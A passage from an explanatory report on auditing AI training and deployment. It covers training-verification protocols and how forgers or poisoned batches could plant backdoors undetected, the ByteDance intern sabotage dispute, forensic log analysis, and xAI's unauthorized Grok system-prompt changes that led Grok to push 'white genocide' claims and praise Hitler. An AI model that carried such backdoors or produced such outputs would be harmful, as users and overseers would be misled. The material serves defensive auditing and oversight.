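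Repeating ten segments took at most 1.4 seconds. Verification as a whole took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as one training run, mainly because the verifier has to train the reference model. The screen added so little that a verifier who has the checkpoints might skip it and train only long enough to set the tolerance. Posting one root per epoch and deleting unused checkpoints reduced peak storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

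Deleting them makes forgery easier, though. A scientist who sees the draws after each epoch knows when the verifier has used up all ten, and can then fabricate the rest of the run without being caught. Nguyen and colleagues suggest selecting each segment independently, so that the scientist can't use earlier draws to predict later ones. They didn't implement the ledger or test the check against forgers who adapt to it. The protocol also doesn't yet require the segments to form one continuous run that ends in the submitted model.

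SciCheck is much weaker against a brief intervention. If someone tampers with a single segment, say to plant a backdoor, the verifier has to draw that segment to catch it. The chance of this was 1.5% to 12% in the experiments. Checking later segments doesn't reveal the tampering because, as Xia and colleagues explain, their steps are still computed correctly from the altered weights. A run of 100,000 steps would have 2,000 segments, so drawing ten would find the altered one 0.5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the verifier would have to repeat 95% of the run.

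### Proof-of-Training-Steps

One alternative is to check every step but use less computation for each check. *PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposed this to catch backdoors while a language model is still in training. After each step, the trainer gives an auditor the new weights and the recipe, including the batch. The auditor repeats the step from the previous weights, updating only the last layers, and compares those layers with the trainer's. The auditor can leave the earlier layers frozen because, in a single step, the change to the last layers doesn't depend on whether the earlier ones change too. In the best case, verification took a third of the training time.

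The experiments used four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The trainer claimed to have used a clean batch but had poisoned part of it, so that a trigger would make the model refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. With about 10% of the batch poisoned, the trainer's last layer was noticeably further from the auditor's than in an honest run for three of the four models. For the fourth, Llama 3.2 1B, the difference appeared only with 50% poisoned, unless the auditor included a few more layers. Hiding three extra poisoned steps more than tripled the distance.

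These results are promising, but Seddik and colleagues report distances, not detection or false-alarm rates. Ten percent is also far more poison than the attacker needed in Banerjee and Aarne's example, and a tiny share spread over a long run might barely change the last layer in any one step. Seddik and colleagues tested the method only on fine-tuning, and it requires the trainer and the auditor to use the same hardware. It also becomes less accurate when the auditor checks several steps at once, because the frozen layers are then out of date.

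### The cost of saving every step

When an auditor checks each step immediately, the trainer can overwrite the old weights. An investigator who arrives nine months later can repeat a step only if someone kept the state it started from. Saving the complete state at every step would let the investigator repeat any of them, but Banerjee and Aarne thought it would need too much storage.

A common way of training uses 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight used in most calculations, 4 for a more precise copy, and 8 for the optimizer's two running averages. For a model with a trillion parameters and a run of 100,000 steps, this gives:

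| What the developer keeps | Calculation | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| One snapshot | 10<sup>12</sup> × 14 bytes | 14 terabytes |
| A snapshot of every step | 100,000 × 14 terabytes | 1.4 exabytes |
| A snapshot every 1,000 steps | 100 × 14 terabytes | 1.4 petabytes |
| A hash of every step, without snapshots | 100,000 × 32 bytes | 3.2 megabytes |

An exabyte is a million terabytes, so few developers would choose the option in the second row. The hashes would fit in an email attachment, and they allow some checks without any stored weights. If someone finds an old checkpoint on a backup disk, they can compare its hash with the log to see whether it is the state recorded for that step. Hashes logged at each restart show whether a job resumed from the state where the last one stopped.

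Nobody can rebuild the weights from a hash, so an investigator with hashes alone can't test the model as it was at step 40,000 or measure how much the next step changed it. To check that step, they would have to repeat the run from the beginning. If the developer also saved occasional snapshots, the investigator can start from the last one before it and compare hashes after every step. The first mismatch shows where the run departed from its recorded recipe, but not what the developer did instead or whether a faulty chip was to blame. The steps between the mismatch and the next snapshot remain unchecked.

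Comparing hashes works only if training repeats exactly. An honest re-run that differs in the last digit of one weight will produce a different hash and fail the comparison, whereas a check that measures the distance between weights can allow for small differences.

### Why large runs don't repeat exactly

Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Adding from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01.

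Training involves huge numbers of such sums. A GPU splits each one among many units that work at the same time, and some programs add the partial results in whatever order the units finish. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese language model, gives this as the typical reason training runs differ. The differences are tiny at first, but they grow because every step builds on the one before, and so the repeated ResNet-20 ended up far from the original.

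Changing equipment adds more differences. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that chips differ in how they round a multiplication followed by an addition, and that the same seed produces different random numbers on different makers' chips. With ordinary software, changing the number of machines also changes which examples go into which batch. The number of machines could easily change in a run that stops and restarts when part of a cluster becomes free.

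Re-running reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for good answers, is further complicated because the model learns from text it generates itself. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by the company Thinking Machines Lab that the same prompt can get different answers depending on how many requests the server handles together. Engineers have since made reinforcement learning fully reproducible too, using new routines that slowed text generation by about 34%.

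### Deterministic training in 2026

Training is deterministic if the same run on the same machines gives exactly the same weights. In 2021, Jia and colleagues tried the deterministic setting in PyTorch, the widely used machine-learning software. It roughly halved the error for ResNet-20 but didn't help with a larger model. *DASH* (January 2026) describes deterministic training as increasingly standard practice in industry. *DeepSeek-V4* reports deterministic routines for pretraining, later training and serving, with "minimal performance overhead". Developers want determinism for their own reasons, since a bug is much easier to find if it happens again in the same place.

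PyTorch guarantees reproducible results only within a single release on a single platform, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). A developer who expects an investigation should therefore keep the original software along with the checkpoints, and may need access to the same type of chip.

Xia and colleagues worked within these limits. They repeated 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the results matched bit for bit. Deterministic training and record-keeping made the 7-billion-parameter model 13% to 50% slower to train. In one test, they put two false entries and a skipped update into a 100-step run, then randomly chose ten steps to check, most of them from steps that looked unusual. The eighth check exposed a false entry at step 35, where the change in the weights was logged as zero but was about 0.085 in the re-run.

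Compared with drawing steps purely at random, favoring unusual steps reduced the audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the trainer had changed the learning rate. It increased the time by 38% where the trainer had skipped updates, because the skipped steps didn't stand out. Xia and colleagues used their knowledge of the attacks to decide how many steps to check, but a real auditor wouldn't have that knowledge.

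Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, went furthest. They trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters so that anyone can repeat any step exactly, on NVIDIA or Apple graphics chips or on an ordinary processor. They hashed the state at every step and published a checkpoint every 100 steps. Each checkpoint takes 10 bytes per parameter, because they kept no second copy of the weights. The checkpoints total about 13 terabytes, whereas saving every step would have taken 1.3 petabytes. Engineering problems interrupted the run several times. After each restart, the team repeated some steps and compared their hashes with the earlier ones, which is a good way to rule out a substituted checkpoint.

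Making training exactly repeatable on any hardware made it about five times slower than with standard PyTorch code, and hashing took about 6 of the 28 seconds in a typical step. Partly for this reason, Donaghy and colleagues used only a tenth as much training data as was used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable model, and their model scored lower on average. One ordinary computer couldn't feasibly repeat the entire run, so they want many volunteers to check a few steps each. A company with a secret dataset can't invite volunteers, so it would have to give an outside checker its data, checkpoints and time on a suitable cluster.

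### Poisoned data in an accurate record

If a developer unknowingly trains on poisoned text and logs it correctly, an investigator could repeat the entire run and get a matching hash at every step. Xia and colleagues explicitly say that their audit cannot detect this kind of poisoning. SciCheck rejected the runs with corrupted data only because the verifier repeated them with the clean data named in the blueprint. If the blueprint had named the corrupted file, the results would have matched.

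A successful re-run still narrows the search for tampering. Donaghy and colleagues say their audit doesn't remove a model's biases but can reveal a backdoor that someone planted with undisclosed data. If every step matches, any poison must be in the recorded data, the recorded code and settings, or the starting model. The investigator then has to search the data itself, for instance with an AI monitor like the one Lamerton and Roger tested.

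## ByteDance in 2024 and the problem of telling sabotage from faults

When a re-run doesn't match the log, the cause may be a person, a bug or a faulty chip. Engineers at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, faced this problem in 2024, when an intern named Tian Keyu interfered with their training jobs. Tian admits to some interference but disputes how long it lasted and whose work it affected. Most of the records that could settle the dispute are unpublished.

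### ByteDance's statement and lawsuit

In October 2024, rumors spread on Chinese social media that an intern had disrupted training on more than 8,000 GPUs and caused tens of millions of dollars in losses. ByteDance said on October 19 that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project, Chen reported in the South China Morning Post. It had also informed his university and industry associations. The company called the rumored figures exaggerated but did not disclose its actual loss, according to Yicai's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*.

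According to an internal ByteDance notice of November 5, quoted in 申妈的朋友圈's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), Tian wrote and altered code in June and July 2024 to attack his team's training jobs because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. ByteDance then sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. The company said the tampering had harmed only a research project, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). These claims all come from ByteDance, which is one party to the dispute.

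The court awarded much less than ByteDance wanted. Bloomberg, which had seen the ruling, reported that the court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of wages plus ByteDance's legal costs, so it is unclear whether the forfeited wages are additional. The court rejected the claim for 8 million yuan and the demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026, and the first judgment had not been published, according to 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026).

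Chinese courts can also treat such acts as crimes. In a separate case, a court sentenced an engineer to five years and ten months in prison. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes it as Beijing's first criminal case over sabotage of an AI model.

### Three accounts of the interference

Tian gave his version at length on a podcast on October 12, 2026. He said that a new intern had been taking colleagues' computing time and stopping their jobs, and that the team's leader had done nothing about it, so he had GPT write a program that stopped or froze the other intern's jobs. He called this wrong and immature but rejected the word "poisoning". Less than 13 hours later, a long written statement with the names of five former colleagues appeared online and described much more extensive interference.

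| | ByteDance, 2024 | Tian, 2026 | Former colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | June and July 2024 | About ten days | March to late July 2024 |
| Actions | Wrote and altered code to attack training jobs | Stopped or froze jobs by hand, about five times | Altered shared software and a model file, and disrupted jobs |
| Work affected | A research project in his team | One other intern's experiments | Two projects, the image generator LlamaGen and the video generator Goku |
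| Motive | Anger over the allocation of resources | Stopping a colleague who mistreated others | A shortage of computing power for his own project |

The colleagues aren't neutral either, since several of them led the affected projects. 凤凰网科技 checked three of the names against public profiles and found that two were joint first authors of Goku. They therefore probably witnessed the failures, but this doesn't confirm who caused them.

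Tian's account has also changed, according to 虎嗅网's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026). In a screenshot that circulated in 2024, he apparently said that somebody else had altered the code and blamed him for it. He now says he never blamed anyone else. The change is a reason to treat his word with caution, but it doesn't show whether he interfered five times or for five months.

### How the colleagues say they traced it

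The only detailed account of the tracing comes from the colleagues' statement. In March 2024, LlamaGen was producing bad results. Its lead author downloaded a fresh copy of a model file the project depended on, and the problem disappeared. Nobody worked out what had been wrong with the old copy. The statement includes what it describes as a commit (a recorded code change) that Tian made that month to corrupt the file. If the commit is genuine, the evidence was in ByteDance's code repository for months. The team could have found the problem in March by comparing the old file's hash with the published version's.

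Goku's training became unstable in the following months. At first it broke down every day or two, and later it could hardly run for two or three hours. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching it around the clock. Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026) retells the statement and calls it one-sided. It adds that one machine in a hundred would behave abnormally, then pass when engineers tested it in isolation.

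On July 30, a team member found altered code on one machine, in the part of PyTorch that decides the order in which a job reads its data. The login record showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used the machine. When the team's leader asked Tian why he had logged in, he said he had wanted to study the code. The team had no further direct evidence and dropped the matter for the day. On July 31, another colleague found scripts in Tian's personal directory that seemed designed to disrupt training. The team compared the scripts with the failures of the previous months, and ByteDance's security staff questioned Tian.

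The login record narrowed the suspects to two, but it was weak evidence on its own because reading a file leaves the same login entry as changing it. The scripts were much stronger evidence if they matched past failures as closely as the colleagues say. 字母榜 reproduces the commit and a piece of altered code from the statement, but not the login log or any record of who stopped which job. A job scheduler's log might show whether Tian had stopped five jobs or hundreds. Neither ByteDance nor Tian had commented on the new claims when 凤凰网科技 published its report on October 13, and no court is known to have ruled on them.

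Some of the alleged changes would not have appeared in commit records. According to *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, a web page by Tian's accusers, he made them inside containers, where Git, the system that records code changes, doesn't track them. His accusers also say that he restored the altered files' original modification dates. Comparing hashes of the installed software and the approved container would still have revealed the changes.

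They add that Tian was in the group chat about the failures and attended the meetings, so he knew what the team planned to check next. A team that starts to suspect a person should discuss the suspicion in a smaller group, even if everyone in the larger one is probably innocent.

### How often training fails for innocent reasons

The team had good reason to look for ordinary faults first. According to Huxiu (虎嗅网), Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, on 16,384 GPUs. That is an average of one every 3.1 hours.

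The total is high because there were so many chips. The rate was one interruption per 50,700 GPU-hours, or almost six years of running time for a single GPU. At that rate, a cluster of 800 GPUs would have an interruption about every 63 hours. Z Finance says Goku ran on several hundred GPUs. If so, interruptions every two or three hours were far more frequent than they would have been at Meta's rate.

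A high failure rate shows that something is wrong, but the cause could be new, badly tested software rather than sabotage. Meta's figure also allows only a rough comparison, because it comes from one run on H100 chips, and failure rates vary with the hardware and with how well engineers know it. A developer can make a better comparison with its own earlier runs if it has logged every failure and recorded either the cause or that nobody could explain it.

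### Bug, hardware fault or deliberate act

Some failures look much the same whatever the cause. The table lists the typical pattern in six records.

| Record | Software bug | Hardware fault | Deliberate act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code commit | Trouble begins with a new version and stops when the team goes back to the old one | No relevant change | A commit without approval, or running code that differs from the approved commit |
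| Configuration hash | Unchanged, or changed by an approved edit | Unchanged | Possibly changed without approval |
| Machine identity | Trouble appears on any machine with the same software | Trouble stays with one machine or part | Trouble may follow one person's or project's jobs |
| Data order | Often as recorded, with the failure returning at the same batch | As recorded, with no failure on a healthy machine | May differ from the record |
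| Login session | Nothing unusual | Nothing unusual until a technician arrives | Perhaps a session with no clear purpose, before the trouble starts |
| Access to checkpoints | The loaded file matches the saved one | A damaged file, with no logged change | Someone changed or replaced the file between saving and loading |

None of these patterns is conclusive. A bug can change the data order, and so can restarting a job on a different number of machines. A hardware fault may appear only when a machine is busy and hot, so a machine that passes tests in isolation may still be faulty. An insider can also use an approved commit or a normal login. The records are most useful in combination, and their timestamps must be accurate enough to show which event came first.

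### A sudden rise in loss, entry by entry

Suppose a team is training a model on 64 machines. Shortly after midnight, the model's loss, a measure of its error, jumps. The team collects the log entries below, which are invented for this example.

| No. | Time | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 11, 16:20 | Code repository | Engineer B changes the data-loading code, and engineer C approves |
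| 2 | June 11, 21:05 | Job scheduler | Run resumes from step 38,000 with the new code; configuration hash 77b0…; installed software matches the approved container on all machines |
| 3 | June 11, 23:40 | Login record | Engineer D logs in to machine 17 for 12 minutes |
| 4 | June 12, 00:10 | Job scheduler | Machine 17 loses its network connection; run restarts on the same machines from step 40,000; configuration hash 77b0… |
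| 5 | June 12, 00:10 | Checkpoint store | The loaded checkpoint has the same hash as the one saved at step 40,000 |
| 6 | June 12, 00:11 | File check | Installed software on machine 17 no longer matches the container; the other 63 machines match |
| 7 | June 12, 00:12 | Data log | Machine 17 reads its batches in the wrong order; the others follow the recorded order |
| 8 | June 12, 00:17 | Experiment tracker | Loss rises from 2.1 to 2.9 |

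B's change to the data-loading code, recorded in entry 1, is the obvious possible cause of the wrong data order. It could be the whole explanation only if something about machine 17 were different, because the new code had run for more than 2,000 steps without trouble and still works on the other 63 machines.

The lost connection in entry 4 suggests a hardware fault. A bad cable or chip can stop a job or corrupt a number, but it is unlikely to make a machine read valid batches in a different order. The configuration hash is the same as in entry 2, so nobody changed the recorded settings. Entry 5 rules out a substituted checkpoint if the saved hash is reliable.

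Entry 6 narrows the search most because it shows that the installed software on machine 17 changed between 21:05 and 00:11. A running program often keeps using the copy of the software it loaded at the start, which would explain why the data order changed only after the restart.

D's session in entry 3 falls within that period, but it doesn't prove that D changed the file. Someone may have stolen D's key, or an automatic update may have changed the software without a login. D may also have botched an attempt to repair the network, which would be a good explanation if a colleague had asked D at 23:30 to look at machine 17. The team should look for that request and for a log of the session's commands before it questions D.

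The team can now test the file by re-running the steps after 40,000 on a healthy machine, once with the original software and once with the altered copy. If only the altered copy makes the loss rise, the altered software is the cause, and the lost connection was probably a coincidence or a side effect. The team would then know what changed, roughly when, and whose account was on the machine, but not whether anyone meant to do harm.

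### What one suspicious match is worth

A pattern that nearly always accompanies sabotage can still be poor evidence of it, because ordinary faults are much more common. Suppose a run has 420 failures, one from sabotage and 419 from faults. Suppose also that a suspicious pattern, such as a loss jump soon after an unexplained login, accompanies 90% of sabotage and only 1% of faults. These figures are invented, though the number of failures loosely resembles Llama 3's total.

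On average, the pattern would accompany 0.9 cases of sabotage and 4.19 faults. The chance that a failure with the pattern is sabotage is therefore

0.9 / (0.9 + 4.19) ≈ 18%

If the team accused people based on this pattern alone, about four out of five of them would be innocent of sabotage. This estimate depends heavily on how common sabotage is, which nobody knows.

| Share of failures that are sabotage | Chance that a match is sabotage |
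|---|---|
| 1 in 42 | 69% |
| 1 in 420 | 18% |
| 1 in 4,200 | 2% |

If the pattern accompanied every act of sabotage, the chance that its appearance meant sabotage would rise only from 18% to 19%. If it accompanied 0.1% of faults instead of 1%, the chance would rise to 68%. Investigators should therefore look for evidence that ordinary faults rarely produce. Altered library code on a single machine is much better evidence than a jump in the loss, although engineers sometimes leave such changes behind when debugging.

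A second clue can also help a lot if it is independent of the first. Suppose the installed software fails its hash check in 80% of sabotage cases and 2% of faults, whether or not the first pattern is present. An incident with both clues would then be sabotage about 90% of the time. But suppose engineers have been patching most of the machines with unexplained logins by hand, so that the software also fails the check in 30% of faults with the first pattern. The chance of sabotage would then be only 36%. Before adding up clues, investigators should ask whether one innocent event could have caused them all.

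These percentages are also for sabotage in general, not sabotage by a particular person. To accuse D, the team would need further evidence that D, and not someone else with D's key, had changed the file. A single anomaly justifies preserving the evidence and investigating further, but not dismissing or publicly naming anyone.

### Preserving evidence before a restart

Teams usually restart a failed run at once because hundreds of expensive chips are idle, but this can destroy evidence. A new container starts from the original package, so replacing the old one may erase the only altered copy of a file. The restarted job may also overwrite temporary logs and eventually delete old checkpoints.

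In the invented case, the team could take machine 17 out of the cluster, leave it switched on, and continue on the others with a spare. It should disconnect the machine from the network but keep a controlled way to read it, since shutting it down would lose the contents of its memory. Then it should copy:

- the files inside the container, with their hashes
- the list of running programs and open connections
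- the checkpoints from before and after the jump
- the configuration and the list of batches
- the scheduler and login records, from the central log and not only from the machine itself

Someone other than the people under suspicion should make the copies and log who handles them. Before questioning anyone, the team should also copy the relevant personal directories, where company rules and the law allow it. In the colleagues' account, the leader questioned Tian on July 30 and a colleague found the scripts a day later. The scripts were still there, but a person who wanted to hide them would have had a night to delete them.

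With eight failures a day, as on the Llama 3 run, no team could do all this every time. A team could instead have software save the small records after each failure and compare the installed files with the approved container. It would then need a full copy only when something didn't match or the same unexplained failure kept coming back.

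## xAI in 2025 and the unauthorized changes to Grok's system prompt

People can also change a trained model's behavior without changing its weights. This happened repeatedly in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok. Grok replies to posts that include "@grok" on X, the social network xAI owns. In February and May, someone changed Grok's system prompt without approval. In July, a fault in other code added old instructions to the prompt. The company publicly explained each episode but released few of the records behind its explanations.

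### How a prompt changes a model without training

A language model writes its answer one token at a time and calculates each token from all the text before it. The system prompt comes at the start of that text, so a sentence added to the prompt can affect every answer as soon as the servers load the new version.

The New York Times tested the effect of Grok's system prompts by asking it 41 political questions through xAI's programming interface with different past system prompts. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that Grok gave no verdict under the prompt of May 16, 2025, when asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the prompt of July 6, which called for "politically incorrect" answers, it named the left. By July 11, the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions. An investigator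 could use the same method to test whether a suspicious prompt explains a suspicious answer, if the company has kept both the prompt and the model it ran on.

The effect of an instruction is hard to predict from its wording. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts". A reviewer who only reads a change to a system prompt may therefore miss a problem that testing would reveal.

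### February: an instruction to ignore critical sources

By February 23, 2025, X users had found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat credits the discovery to screenshots by a user called Wyatt Walls. Users could find the instruction because xAI deliberately left its prompts visible.

Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). He added that the employee, whom he did not name, had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out.

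Babuschkin evidently knew who had made the change, but he may have learned this from the employee's admission rather than from a log. xAI did not say when the change was made, so outsiders can't tell how long the instruction was live. It is more worrying that one person could apparently change the live prompt alone.

### May 14: a change that got around review

In mid-May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. One user had asked about a baseball player's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Users shared examples. The answers stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of the earlier ones. xAI didn't respond to reporters for more than a day.

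The company then said that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the X bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. "PST" on May 14. The change required Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made it had bypassed the existing review process, according to the statement, which VentureBeat printed in full.

xAI gave the time of the change as 3:15 a.m. PST, but California was on daylight time in May. The change happened at 11:15 UTC if xAI meant standard time, or 10:15 UTC if it meant local time. An investigator searching login records for the person responsible would have to check both times. The public replies could have been used to check xAI's account of the time, because each post on X has its own timestamp, but the deletions removed some of those replies from view.

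xAI's statement didn't identify who made the change, include its text, or explain how it got past review. In the statement, xAI promised to stop "xAI employees" from editing the prompt without review, which suggests that an employee, or someone with an employee's login, was responsible. Grok generated a reply blaming "some rogue employee", but this isn't evidence, because nothing suggests that Grok could read xAI's change records.

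Without the text of the change, outsiders also couldn't test how much of Grok's behavior it explained. NPR reports that Grok engaged in Holocaust denial in May too, and that xAI blamed the same modification. An instruction about South Africa wouldn't obviously have that effect. Anyone with the old and new prompts could have checked by running the same questions under both.

### July: old instructions from other code

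The July episode was the most damaging of the three, and xAI explained it in the most detail. Grok praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The company's statement, which the Dutch web page *groks instructies* reproduces, gives this sequence in Pacific time:

- **July 7, about 11 p.m.:** An update to code upstream of the bot goes live and unexpectedly appends a set of outdated instructions to what Grok receives.
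- **July 8, morning:** The company observes "undesired responses" and starts to investigate.
- **July 8, about 3:13 p.m.:** It switches the bot off on X.

xAI's staff tested variations of the instructions and identified three lines as the cause: instructions not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of a post, and to reply like a human. Together they led Grok to go along with whatever views were already in a thread, including hate speech. The company deleted the appended instructions and simulated the original threads to confirm that the fix worked.

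xAI did not call this change unauthorized, and it did not say who wrote or reviewed the update or why the old instructions were still in the code. The statement also quotes one of the lines in two versions, "tell like it is" and "tell it like it is". Even this small difference would change the hash, so nobody could use the statement to verify a copy of the prompt.

The published prompt had also included an instruction to give "politically incorrect" answers since about July 6, and xAI removed that instruction on July 8 as well. The two changes had similar wording and were in effect at the same time, so timing alone can't separate their effects. The staff's tests might separate them, but xAI published only the tests' conclusions.

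### What became of the May remedies

In May, xAI had promised to publish its prompts on GitHub so that the public could review "every prompt change". It had also promised to add checks before prompt changes and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI published system prompts in a repository that by November 2025 covered Grok 3, Grok 4, the X bot and other features, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading systems. Some of xAI's entries were precise enough to be useful. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes a July 15 change in which xAI instructed Grok not to trust web sources about its own identity. xAI later added the words "even when asked" to that instruction.

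xAI's public prompt repository didn't always match the live system. In July, the programmer Simon Willison searched its history for the "politically correct" line that xAI blamed and didn't find it. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, he called manual publishing "clearly not adequate" and suggested that the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Automatically copying the prompt files would still have missed the extra lines behind the July fault, because they came from other code.

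xAI later went months without updating the published prompts. At the end of May 2026, *grok-prompts by xai-org*, a page on the software-tracking site SourcePulse, listed the last change as six months earlier. xAI may not have changed any prompts in that time, but it had changed them several times in ten days in July 2025. Willison (2026) wrote that Anthropic was the only major lab publishing the prompts of its chat systems. xAI's encyclopedia, Grokipedia, also stopped reviewing edits in April 2026 without announcing it, as DiResta and Robertson (2026) describe in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*.

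Outsiders can't verify the additional checks because xAI never described them. The July update went live despite what the company called its standard evaluations and tests, and xAI then promised further "pre-release processes". A rule that protects only the prompt file would not have covered that update.

Round-the-clock monitoring should have helped in July, when the Grok bot ran with the wrong instructions for about 16 hours, starting late at night. The monitoring team may have existed, but the response was slow. Even if xAI first noticed the problem at noon, it took more than three hours to switch the bot off.

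California and New York have since passed incident-reporting laws, but it isn't clear that these would reveal the missing details. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists the four kinds of event the laws cover, which include a breach of the weights that causes death or injury but not an unauthorized prompt that produces offensive answers. The institute found no public information on whether xAI reports incidents to governments, and lowered the company's overall grade from D to F.

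### The record that would settle such a case

SOC 2 criterion CC8.1 already calls for companies to authorize and document changes. An investigator looking into a prompt change would want six items, most of which xAI left out of its public account.

| Item | What it would have settled at xAI |
|---|---|
| Old and new text, or their hashes | Whether the May instruction explains all the answers that xAI blamed on it |
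| Author, with the login session | Which account made the May change, and from where |
| Reviewer and decision | Whether anyone approved the July update, and whether they saw the old instructions |
| Time it went live, in UTC | How long the February instruction was active, and which hour in May to search |
| Servers that received it | Whether the May change reached only the X bot |
| Any bypass of review | Whether someone used emergency access, edited a server directly or approved their own change |

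A system prompt is short, so a company can easily store the full text of every version. If it wants to keep the wording secret, it can publish a hash of each version at the time and show the text to an investigator later.

### Comparing the approved prompt with the live one

An approval log has no entry for a change that skipped approval. To find such a change, a developer has to compare what the servers are using with what was approved.

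Suppose the bank from the earlier example runs its mortgage assistant on eight servers, and a program records the hash of each server's prompt every five minutes. All times are in UTC.

| Time | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| March 9, 10:50 | Approval log | Prompt 31, hash 4c1d…; written by engineer E, approved by engineer F |
| March 9, 16:10 | Live check | 4c1d… on all eight servers |
| March 20, 02:05 | Live check | 4c1d… on all eight servers |
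| March 20, 02:10 | Live check | 4c1d… on five servers, d83a… on three |
| March 20, 02:15 | Live check | d83a… on all eight servers |

The approval log has no entry for d83a…, so the bank is serving a prompt that nobody approved. The change began between 02:05 and 02:10 and reached every server by 02:15. It spread more like a normal release than like someone editing eight servers by hand, so the investigator should start with the logins to the release tool. The program also saved the new text, which has one more sentence than prompt 31: "Always recommend the ten-year fixed loan first."

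The bank now knows what changed and when, but it needs the login records to find out who made the change. If the intruder had used two stolen accounts, one to write the change and one to approve it, as in LiteLLM's October release, the bank would have learned nothing, because d83a… would have appeared in the approval log.

The bank's program should hash the complete instructions just before they enter the model. At xAI in July, a check of the stored prompt file would have found nothing wrong, because the extra lines were added later. The complete instructions often contain details that can change between requests, such as the date, and xAI's published files are templates with gaps for the software to fill. To account for this, the bank can fill the approved template with fixed test values, have the live system do the same, and compare the results. It should also inspect a sample of real requests,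 in case the live system treats test requests differently.

An intruder who controls a server could make it report the approved hash. A separate team could guard against this by sending the assistant the same questions from outside every day and looking for sudden changes in its answers. X users did something similar in February when they got Grok to show its instructions. Asking a model for its prompt is less reliable than reading the prompt on the server, since the model can misquote it.

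If the hashes match but the answers are still strange, the investigator may find the cause in what users sent, since an attack through user input can succeed even when every server has the approved prompt. In August 2026, Grok posted offensive messages after users exploited a loophole involving their profile texts, according to IBTimes UK (2026).

### Filters, flags and weights

The same comparison works for other parts of a deployed system, with some differences in what to record.

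| Part | Approved reference | What to read from the live system |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | Hashes of its rules and model; the score at which it blocks a request | The same values, and its verdicts on requests that it should block |
| Feature flags | The value of each flag and the users it applies to | The values the servers apply to each group of users |
| Weights | Hash of the approved release and of every converted copy | Hash of the files as each server loads them |

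A safety filter is a separate program that blocks harmful requests or answers. Someone can disable it without changing its files, for example by raising the score needed to block a request from 0.5 to 0.99 or by routing some requests past it. The test requests should therefore follow the same path as real users' requests.

A feature flag is a switch that turns a function on or off without a new release, often for only some users. If someone turns off a filter for 1% of accounts, a check that uses one test account will probably miss it, so the check has to include the rule that selects the accounts. Flag histories could also matter in court. In November 2026, two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over Grok's sexualized images, alleging that a "spicy mode" was built to produce nudity, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to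 produce nudity* (2026). If a flag controls that mode, its history would show who turned it on and for which users.

To check weights, the developer hashes the files on the server and compares the result with the reference hash from the approval. A mismatch may be innocent, because developers often convert weights to a less precise format to save memory or split them among several chips, and either step produces files with new hashes. They should log each conversion with the hashes before and after it, and have someone repeat the conversion from the approved file to confirm the result.

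A model with a trillion parameters at 2 bytes each has 2 terabytes of weights. A program that hashes 2 gigabytes a second would need about 17 minutes to check them, or about two minutes if eight copies of the program ran in parallel on separate parts. The check is best done while the server loads the files, because it has to read them anyway. An intruder could still alter the weights in memory afterward, so the developer should occasionally reload them from the approved files or hash the copy in memory.

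## OpenAI and Hugging Face in 2026, an intrusion reconstructed from two companies' logs

xAI explained its prompt changes but released few of its records. After an intrusion in July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face published much more, including timelines with events listed to the minute. Outsiders can see what each company recorded, what its staff made of the records at the time, and where the two accounts agree.

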